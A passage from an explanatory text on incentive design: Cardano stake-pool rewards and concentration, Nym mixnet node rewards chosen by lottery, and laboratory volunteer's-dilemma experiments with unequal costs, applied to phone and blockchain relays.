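The theorem assumes that nobody owns more than 1/k of the stake or runs more than one pool, that people care only about rewards, and that at least k + 1 operators could make a profit. It shows that this outcome is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. In simulations, far-sighted players who responded to one another in turn reached it quickly. On a Cardano test network with a target of 100 pools and no own-stake bonus, people created more than 900 pools, and the leading 100 held about 70 per cent of the stake.

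Suppose α is 0.3 and the four operators own 5, 2, 40 and 1 per cent of all stake, in the order of the table. The bonus changes their potential profits to 29.6, 24.9, 27.7 and 12.7. The third operator now takes the second operator's place, although its server costs 6 more to run. The designer accepts this extra cost to discourage people from running several pools.

### One owner posing as several

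The target is a number of pools, and one owner can register many. An owner who runs several pools on one server also splits the server's cost among them. Suppose there is no bonus and the cheapest operator opens a second pool, so that each of its pools costs 5. Each then has a potential profit of 45, compared with 36 for the best rival, so the owner wins both places and gains 18 instead of 10.

Delegators have no immediate reason to object, because their earnings on 1 per cent of the stake rise from 0.60 to 0.72. The system still has two pools, but the same person controls them and a single server failure stops both.

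The own-stake bonus makes this harder, because an owner with several pools has to divide its stake among them. But at α = 0.3, the cheapest operator can put 2.5 per cent in each pool and have a potential profit of 34.0 per pool, compared with 27.7 for the rival who owns 40 per cent. The rival wins a place only if α is above 0.67.

Brünjes and colleagues show that the stake needed to win several places grows in proportion to the number of places. But an owner whose pools cost no more than a rival's never needs more stake per pool than that rival has pledged, so the bonus gives little protection when rivals pledge almost nothing. In their example with a target of ten pools and α = 0.5, an owner who wants five of them needs 9.9 per cent of all stake. Even an enormous bonus would raise this only to 10.0 per cent, so someone with a tenth of the stake could still control half the pools.

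Brünjes and colleagues also discuss a result that a system can give every participant equal power, whatever their stake, only if running two nodes costs one owner more than it would cost two owners to run one each. No system with anonymous users can ensure this.

### What happened on Cardano

Henin's *V2 roadmap* (2026) gives the current settings as k = 500 and α = 0.3. In April 2026, according to Henin's *Where stake concentrates across the pool population* (2026), a full pool held 77 million ada, one five-hundredth of the total supply of about 38.5 billion. But pools held only 21.2 billion ada in total, enough to fill 275, so the target of 500 full pools was unattainable however people divided their stake. A cap based on the ada actually in pools would have been about 42 million.

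About 2,700 pools had some stake, but only about 730 had the 3 million ada needed to produce blocks reliably. The table divides these productive pools by owner.

| Owners | Productive pools | Share of productive stake |
|---|---|---|
| 83 identified owners, 71 of them with several pools | 449 | 76.7% |
| Operators who appear to run one pool each | 284 | 23.3% |

The 730 pools therefore have at most 367 separate owners, and probably fewer, since some links between pools are hard to detect. The ten largest owners held 39 per cent of the productive stake. Concentration has also grown. *SPO incentives*, by Input Output, the company that developed Cardano, reports that the number of owners with several pools rose from 23 to 85, while the number of independent pools fell from 555 to 291.

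Input Output puts the median income of a single-pool operator at about 25,000 ada a year, or $6,250 at $0.25 per ada. That covers the servers but not the operator's time. Operators with two pools earn about 68,700 ada.

### Why the own-stake bonus did not stop it

The bonus adds at most 0.68 per cent a year to an operator's own stake. Operators receive it on top of the ordinary reward, because the formula also counts pledged ada towards the pool's total stake. With the April figures, a full pool owned entirely by its operator earns about 2.9 per cent before costs, slightly more than the 2.3 per cent that delegators earn. Henin compares the bonus alone unfavourably with the delegators' return, which leaves out the ordinary reward on pledged ada.

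The pledge bonus is too small to influence where delegators go. An operator who passed the whole bonus on to the pool would have to pledge about 11 million ada, worth nearly 3 million dollars, to raise its delegators' return by 0.1 percentage points. Delegators often ignore larger differences. Input Output reports that 66 per cent of retail delegators were in pools with little pledge whose owners had several pools, and that these pools paid 2.18 per cent. Nearly full pools with independent operators and equally little pledge paid 2.34 per cent but had only 2.7 per cent of the delegators. Delegators seem to choose pools they have heard of instead of making the far-sighted comparison assumed in the theorem.

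An owner who can attract delegators also earns more from another pool than from the pledge bonus. A million ada of pledge earns a bonus of at most 6,800 ada a year, while every productive pool may charge a fixed fee of at least 170 ada per five-day accounting period, or about 12,400 ada a year before any margin. The owner can also split the same pledge among several full pools without reducing the total bonus.

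Of the 48 owners with enough stake to fill at least one pool, 42 pledged less than 2 per cent of it. Ten of the 42 are exchanges or custodians, which cannot pledge ada that belongs to their customers. The other 32 could pledge more but don't. In each accounting period, 95.6 per cent of the money set aside for the pledge bonus goes unclaimed.

New operators get even less from the bonus, because the formula reduces it steeply in pools that are not full. Brünjes and colleagues added this reduction so that an operator's own stake would not count too heavily while its pool was small. A pool that is one-tenth full can receive at most 0.3 per cent of the largest possible bonus. In a pool that is 30 per cent full, an operator who owns all the stake gets a bonus 16 per cent smaller than one who owns 71 per cent of it.

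### Attempts to change the rules

Cardano Improvement Proposals' *Utilization-Scaled Pledge Bonus* would multiply the bonus by the fraction of the pool that is full. An owner who split the ada in one pool among ten, and attracted no delegators, would then lose 90 per cent of the bonus. But the proposal wrongly assumes that the current bonus does not depend on how full the pool is. Under the current formula, this owner already loses 99 per cent. The change would therefore increase bonuses for part-full pools and weaken the penalty for splitting, which it is meant to strengthen.

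A simpler idea is to raise the target. At k = 1,000, the cap would halve and the ada now in pools could fill 550 of them. The main objection, recorded in the Cardano Parameter Committee's *Apr 30, 2026* (2026) meeting notes, is that an earlier increase hardly spread the stake because large pools split. The committee reached no agreement. DRepTalk's *Ikigai's ₳103,000 reimbursement goes unpaid for the third time* reported a poll in which 23 pools had voted against the increase and 17 for it by early October. In a 2023 poll described in Lido Nation's *Optimal pool count*, 69 per cent of the 796 pools that took part wanted 1,000, but they held only 41 per cent of the stake.

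Reformers have also tried to reduce the minimum fixed fee from 170 to 75 ada. The fee takes more than half the reward of a pool that produces one block per period, which drives delegators away from small pools. The proposal, published on CardanoCube, also says that Input Output's researchers once thought a high minimum deterred owners from splitting their stake across pools, but now think it more likely encourages splitting, because owners collect the fee once per pool.

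The cut first went to a vote in July 2026, together with an unrelated technical change. It failed with 34.5 per cent of pool stake in favour, short of the 51 per cent it needed, according to DRepTalk's *Cerkoryn submits the 75 ada minimum pool fee cut on its own*. Its supporters resubmitted it without the technical change, so that pools would have no vote. It then needed 67 per cent support from the representatives who vote on behalf of ada holders, but had 44.2 per cent when it expired in October, according to DRepTalk's *Cardano proposal to lower the minimum pool fee to 75 ada expires*.

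Another proposal, which Henin (2026) sums up as "no pledge, no reward", would limit each pool's reward according to its operator's own stake. This would make splitting expensive. It would also hurt many of the independent operators it is meant to help, because four fifths of the stake in productive single-operator pools is in pools with almost no pledge.

In the roadmap, Henin suggests having owners declare the links between their pools. The owner of a full pool could open another either by pledging a substantial new sum or by publicly registering the new pool as an offshoot of the first. Cardano could then apply limits to owners as well as pools. The new pledge would have to be large enough that owners preferred to declare the link, but small enough for a genuine newcomer to afford.

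### Nym: a target number chosen by lottery

A mix network sends each encrypted packet through several servers, called mix nodes, which delay and reorder packets so that an observer cannot match incoming and outgoing ones. Volunteers run the servers of Tor, a well-known anonymity network, but Diaz, Halpin and Kiayias point out in *Reward Sharing for Mixnets* that the number of Tor servers had stayed between six and seven thousand for seven years. They adapt Cardano's formula to pay Nym's nodes, so that the network can grow with demand.

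The target number of nodes comes from the expected traffic. In one example, the network has to carry 12 gigabits per second through three layers of nodes, and each node can handle 100 megabits per second. It therefore needs 120 nodes per layer, or 360 active nodes. Another 360 wait on standby in case demand doubles. The number of rewarded nodes, K, is therefore 720, and each node's stake is capped at 1/720 of the total.

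Every hour, a public lottery draws 720 of the registered nodes. A node's chance of being drawn depends on its stake, up to the cap. The first 360 drawn are active and the rest are on standby. Each drawn node receives

R/(1 + α) × ρ × Kσ × (ω + αλ),

where ρ is the share of packets it forwards correctly, Kσ is how full its stake is, and ω is its share of the work. An active hour counts as ten times as much work as a standby hour, so ω is 1/396 for an active node and 1/3,960 for one on standby.

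In the equilibrium that Diaz and colleagues describe, exactly 720 nodes have full stakes. The lottery then draws all of them every hour, and each is active half the time. As with the lottery for phones, the designer gets an exact number of active nodes, and the nodes share the work equally over time. Nym can run this lottery because its blockchain lists the nodes and supplies the shared random numbers.

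The formula also reduces each node's income when the number of nodes exceeds the target. Suppose the same stake is spread evenly over 1,440 nodes, and the operators own a negligible part of it. Each node is half full, so it earns half as much per draw, and the lottery draws it half as often. Its average income falls to a quarter, and the network's total payout falls by half. The server still costs about 200 dollars a month, by Diaz and colleagues' estimate, so some operators would presumably leave.

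Nym needs separate owners more than Cardano does, because an owner who controls every node on a packet's route can link its sender to its recipient. The lottery therefore puts all of an owner's known nodes in the same layer. Since each packet passes through one node per layer, those nodes can never make up a whole route. But an owner can evade this rule by registering nodes under different names. An owner who secretly ran a fifth of the nodes in each layer would control the whole route of about one packet in 125. Only the own-stake bonus also discourages this, and it has the same weakness as on Cardano if honest operators pledge little.

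The live network has used a simpler version. Nym's *Governance proposal* describes an active set of 240 nodes, each credited with 1/240 of the work, leaving none for nodes on standby. The proposal extends the rewards to gateways, the servers where traffic enters and leaves the network, and calculates each node's share according to its layer.

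## Laboratory volunteers with unequal costs

Most of these designs assume that owners, or the software acting for them, respond to costs roughly as an equilibrium predicts. This assumption is hard to believe for the fully mixed equilibrium when costs differ, because in that equilibrium the relays with the highest costs volunteer most often. Experiments can show whether people behave this way. Most of them use the volunteer's dilemma, in which players share a benefit, whereas paid phone relays compete for a prize.

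### The swimmer and the non-swimmers

Suppose two players have the same benefit, U, but volunteering costs the first K1 and the second K2. They abstain with probabilities q1 and q2. As in the game with equal costs, each player is indifferent when the other's probability of abstaining equals their own cost-benefit ratio, so q2 = K1/U and q1 = K2/U.

If the benefit is 100 and the costs are 20 and 80, the low-cost player volunteers with probability 0.2 and the high-cost player with probability 0.8.

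With more players, the *other* players' abstention probabilities, multiplied together, must equal a player's own cost-benefit ratio. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, solves these conditions for N players:

q_i = (U_i/K_i) × [(K_1/U_1) × (K_2/U_2) × … × (K_N/U_N)]^(1/(N−1)).

The term in square brackets is the same for everyone, so the player with the lowest cost relative to its benefit abstains most. In Diekmann's example, three bystanders, only one of whom can swim, see somebody drowning in a lake. In the mixed equilibrium, each non-swimmer is more likely to jump in than the swimmer. The swimmer would jump unless somebody else were very likely to, so the non-swimmers have to jump often to keep the swimmer indifferent between jumping and waiting. If the benefit is 100 and jumping costs the swimmer 40 and the others 50, the swimmer jumps 21 per cent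 of the time and each non-swimmer 37 per cent.

This equilibrium disappears if the swimmer's cost is much lower than the others'. When the non-swimmers' cost is 50 and the swimmer's is below 25, the formula gives the swimmer a probability of abstaining above 1. There is still an equilibrium in which the swimmer and one non-swimmer randomize and the third person never jumps, and that non-swimmer is again more likely to jump than the swimmer.

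There is also a pure equilibrium in which the swimmer always jumps and the others never do. Diekmann gives two reasons to expect it. One is the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people who cannot talk settle on the solution that stands out. The other is risk dominance, a test by Harsanyi and Selten that multiplies the players' losses from departing from each equilibrium and compares the products. In the pair with costs of 20 and 80, if the low-cost player is expected to volunteer, that player loses 80 by failing to act, and the other loses 80 by volunteering needlessly. If the high-cost player is expected to volunteer, each loses only 20 by departing. The products are 6,400 and 400, so the equilibrium with the low-cost volunteer is risk dominant.

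### Diekmann's students

Diekmann recruited 328 students in the cafeteria of the University of Mannheim and gave each of them one of ten versions of the game on paper. The benefit was 100 points, worth 10 German marks. The analysis covers the 301 students who correctly worked out what they would earn if the others chose as they expected. The table shows rates of volunteering, converted from Diekmann's abstention rates.

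| Own cost | Other players' costs | Mixed equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 61% |
| 40 | 50 | 50% | 67% |
| 50 | 40 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 50 | 50% | 95% |
| 50 | 10 | 90% | 19% |
| 20 | 80 | 20% | 84% |
| 80 | 20 | 80% | 7% |
| 50 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 16% | 28% |
| 40 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 1% | 30% |
| 50 | 40, 50, 50, 50 | 20% | 56% |

In pairs with unequal costs, the students did the opposite of what the mixed equilibrium predicts, and were better off as a result. At the observed rates, a pair with costs of 20 and 80 would have at least one volunteer 85 per cent of the time, almost the same as in the mixed equilibrium, but the pair's average cost would be 22 instead of 68.

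The five-person results are less clear. Students with a cost of 50 volunteered 56 per cent of the time, and those with a cost of 40 volunteered 30 per cent of the time. The mixed equilibrium predicts this order, but both rates are far above the predicted ones. Diekmann suspected that the 56 per cent was a fluke. It comes from only 27 students, and three earlier experiments with equal costs had never produced so much volunteering. Even without that figure, being the low-cost player clearly encouraged volunteering less in a larger group. Students with a cost of 40 had volunteered 67 per cent of the time in pairs.

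Diekmann's students had no actual partners and made a single decision in this game, so the results show how people judge the situation before they have any experience of it.

### Seeing the other person's cost

In *Cost asymmetry and incomplete information in a volunteer's dilemma experiment*, Healy and Pate (2018) had 144 students play 24 rounds in real groups of two or six, with new partners each round. The benefit was a dollar, and each player's cost was either 20 or 60 cents each round. Players saw the costs in their group in some sessions and only their own in others. After each round, they learned whether anyone had volunteered, but not how many had.

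The table gives the results for pairs. The mixed equilibrium applies only when players can see both costs.

| Own cost | Partner's cost | Mixed equilibrium | Observed, costs visible | Observed, costs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 20 cents | 80% | 51.4% | 79.8% |
| 20 cents | 60 cents | 40% | 91.9% | 76.5% |
| 60 cents | 20 cents | 80% | 15.7% | 38.1% |
| 60 cents | 60 cents | 40% | 37.0% | 34.3% |

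When players could see both costs, a player with a cost of 20 cents was much more likely to volunteer if the partner's cost was 60 cents than if it was also 20. In the mixed equilibrium, the partner's higher cost would instead have halved that player's rate of volunteering.

The general level of costs seems to matter less, at least in large groups. In Kopányi-Peuker's one-shot experiment, where everyone in a group had the same cost, raising it from 5 to 8 euros reduced volunteering by 11 percentage points in groups of three and cut the share of those groups with a volunteer from 67 to 41 per cent. The increase had no statistically significant effect in larger groups. In groups of 39, for example, 23 per cent volunteered at both costs. Studying economics reduced volunteering about as much as the higher cost did in groups of three, so owners with identical phones might still behave quite differently.

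Healy and Pate's groups of six with unequal costs had three low-cost and three high-cost players. At these costs, no equilibrium has all six players randomising, because the low-cost players would have to abstain with a probability above 1. In the equilibrium that Healy and Pate use instead, each low-cost player volunteers 55 per cent of the time and the high-cost players never do. The observed rates were 53 and 6.5 per cent. Equilibrium theory can evidently predict behaviour quite well when the predicted volunteers are the low-cost players.

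### Hidden costs

When players' costs are hidden from each other, the theory no longer predicts the paradox, for the same reason that hidden costs gave the phones a threshold. Suppose that, in a pair, low-cost players always volunteer and high-cost players never do. A player's partner is equally likely to have either cost, so abstaining is worth 50 cents on average. Volunteering is worth 80 cents to a low-cost player and 40 cents to a high-cost one, so neither type gains by switching. In the experiment, players volunteered 78 per cent of the time at the low cost and 36 per cent at the high cost. The difference is in the predicted direction but much smaller than predicted.

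In groups of six with hidden costs, low-cost players volunteered 60 per cent of the time and high-cost players 11 per cent. Healy and Pate predicted 55 per cent and zero, assuming that each player's cost was independent and equally likely to be low or high. But the costs came in blocks of three, so a low-cost player always had at least two other low-cost players in the group. If players knew this, as Healy and Pate say they did, the equilibrium rate for low-cost players is 42 per cent.

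Across all groups, hiding the costs raised volunteering from 37.5 to 46.5 per cent, yet players earned less because the extra volunteering was poorly distributed. When volunteering cost one member of a pair 20 cents and the other 60, the observed rates imply that neither volunteered about 7 per cent of the time when costs were visible and 15 per cent when they were hidden. The average cost to the pair rose from 28 to 38 cents.

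Players were also 7 percentage points less likely to volunteer after a round in which they had abstained and still received the benefit. Only one of the 144 players volunteered in every round, and only three never volunteered.

Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2020), in *Volunteering at the Workplace under Incomplete Information*, studied the question outside the laboratory, with nearly 2,800 workers on an online labour market, and found that team size did not matter. In Healy and Pate's experiment, individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but those groups were slightly more likely to have at least one volunteer.

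### Noisy best responses

Quantal response equilibrium explains much of this behaviour by assuming that people make mistakes, but less often when the mistake would reduce their payoff more. Each player chooses by the same logit rule as the learning relays, with noise μ = 1/β, and correctly allows for the other players' mistakes. The learning relays therefore settle at quantal response equilibria.

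The pair with costs of 20 and 80 shows how noise reverses the paradox. Suppose each player at first expects the other to volunteer with probability one half. Abstaining is then worth 50 to both, while volunteering is worth 80 to the low-cost player and 20 to the high-cost player. The low-cost player therefore leans towards volunteering and the high-cost player towards abstaining. Once each expects this of the other, both tendencies become stronger.

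Kawagoe, Takizawa and Yamamori (2023) compared several models of behaviour in *Asymmetric volunteer's dilemma game* and found that quantal response equilibrium fitted best. An earlier version, *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues, 2019), estimates μ at 32.8 points for Diekmann's data. Solving the equations with that value gives the following rates of volunteering.

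| Costs in the group | Low-cost player: model | Low-cost player: observed | High-cost player: model | High-cost player: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 50 | 66% | 67% | 38% | 45% |
| 10 and 50 | 88% | 95% | 24% | 19% |
| 20 and 80 | 89% | 84% | 11% | 7% |
| 40 and four of 50 | 38% | 30% | 30% | 56% |

With a single noise value, the model comes close to all six results for pairs, but it does not explain the unusual result for groups of five.

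The 2019 version uses the Akaike information criterion to compare the models on Diekmann's data and on a new experiment at Chuo University in Japan. The criterion measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower values are better. The next table adds a score for a model in which everybody tosses a fair coin.

| Model | Diekmann's data | Chuo experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal response equilibrium | 254 | 407 |
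| The same, plus a dislike of unequal payoffs | 256 | 410 |
| Noisy best response to people who toss coins | 288 | 414 |
| Everybody tosses a coin | 337 | 424 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 561 | 475 |

The mixed equilibrium fits worse than a coin flip in both experiments. Adding a dislike of inequality hardly improves the fit, so noise accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the mixed equilibrium. In the Chuo data, even the best model fits only modestly better than a coin flip.

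The Chuo experiment also varied the benefits. Students played for real money in groups of two or three, and volunteering cost some of them 200 yen and others 400 yen. In all three games where everyone had the same benefit, the low-cost players volunteered more often. In the pairs, 87 per cent of them volunteered, compared with 13 per cent of the high-cost players. In the other six games, the high-cost players also had a larger benefit, and in five of those they volunteered more often. For example, when the low-cost player stood to receive 350 yen and the high-cost player 600 yen, 33 per cent of low-cost players and 47 per cent of high-cost players volunteered, and 40 per cent of pairs had no volunteer. Each game had only 10 to 15 groups, so the figures for individual games are rough.

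Kawagoe and colleagues conclude that risk dominance does not reliably predict who volunteers, because in all of these games it favours an equilibrium with a low-cost volunteer. A low-cost player seems to stand out as the likely volunteer only when the cost is also clearly low relative to what that player gains.

### Taking turns or leaving it to one

When the same people meet repeatedly, they can take turns volunteering. Przepiorka, Bouman and de Kwaadsteniet (2020), in *The emergence of conventions in the repeated volunteer's dilemma*, had 64 groups of three play for 48 rounds and, after each round, showed everyone who had volunteered. The benefit was 80 cents and volunteering cost 50 cents, except that in half of the groups it cost one member only 30. The table gives the share of rounds that belonged to an unbroken pattern with exactly one volunteer per round.

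| Group | One member always volunteers | All three take turns |
|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 6% | 34% |
| One member with a lower cost | 30% | 7% |

When costs were unequal, the lone volunteer was almost always the low-cost member. But these conventions took time to form, and some groups never formed one. More than half of the rounds in each condition were not part of any stable pattern, even counting turn-taking between two of the three members.

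If the low-cost member always volunteers, that member earns 50 cents a round and the other two earn 80 each. If all three take turns, the low-cost member averages 70 cents and the others about 63, but the group earns 13 cents less in total. The groups with unequal costs therefore tended to use the cheaper arrangement, although it left the volunteer with the lowest payoff.

Przepiorka and colleagues measured how much each participant cared about other people's payoffs and grouped similar people together. When all members had equal costs, the more considerate groups took turns less than the self-interested ones and more often had two or three volunteers at once. The self-interested groups seem to have noticed sooner that taking turns would benefit them. Concern for others made no clear difference to whether a low-cost member ended up volunteering alone.

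A second study, with 240 participants, found that lone volunteering emerged only when one member had a lower cost, and not when a member stood out in some other way. The size of the cost difference also matters. According to Przepiorka and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Diekmann and Przepiorka, in *Take one for the team!*, found that some groups still took turns when the difference was small.

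Riyanto and Roy also saw perfect turn-taking only when costs were equal. In Kloosterman and Mago's repeated two-player game, the low-cost player was more likely to volunteer, but behavior varied widely among pairs whose costs were unequal and fixed. When the higher cost moved at random between the two players, pairs could have kept their total cost low by having the player with the lower cost volunteer each time, but they did not follow this rule perfectly.

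### What carries over to relays

Blockchain relayers most closely resemble these volunteers because they share a benefit, one upload is enough, and the ledger shows who acted. If one relayer has a clearly lower cost, the experiments suggest it will gradually take over the uploading. That would save fees but make its address the obvious suspect, which defeats the purpose of having many relayers.

Phone relays compete for a prize, so the size of the effects may not carry over, but the same reasoning applies because in both games each player has less reason to act when others do. In the earlier example of an old phone and a new one, the mixed equilibrium had the old phone active 80 per cent of the time and the new phone 40 per cent. If both instead followed the logit rule with a β of 3, they would settle with the old phone active 17 per cent of the time and the new phone 83 per cent. Risk dominance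 also favours the equilibrium in which only the new phone is active.

Owners may accept this division more readily than the laboratory volunteers would, because under a prize the relay that does the work does not earn less than the others.

Healy and Pate's hidden-cost sessions are a better guide to phones at a festival than the repeated games in which everyone saw who had volunteered, because the phones have no information about one another's costs or about which ones were active. Having phones broadcast whether they are charging might bring the benefits of visible costs, but where relays share a benefit, an owner who wants someone else to relay has a reason to falsely report a flat battery.

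Software can follow a mixed equilibrium exactly, which people in these experiments seldom did. A designer could even give every phone the same probability of being active, whatever its cost. But owners would still decide whether to leave the software on. Suppose two phones have costs of 20 and 80, each owner gains 100 if at least one phone is active, and each phone is set to be active half the time. The owner of the high-cost phone gets 35 on average with the software running and 50 with it switched off. The owner of the low-cost phone gets 65 on average with the standard setting and 80 by keeping the phone always active. Both owners have a reason to override the designer, and if they do, only the low-cost phone will be active.
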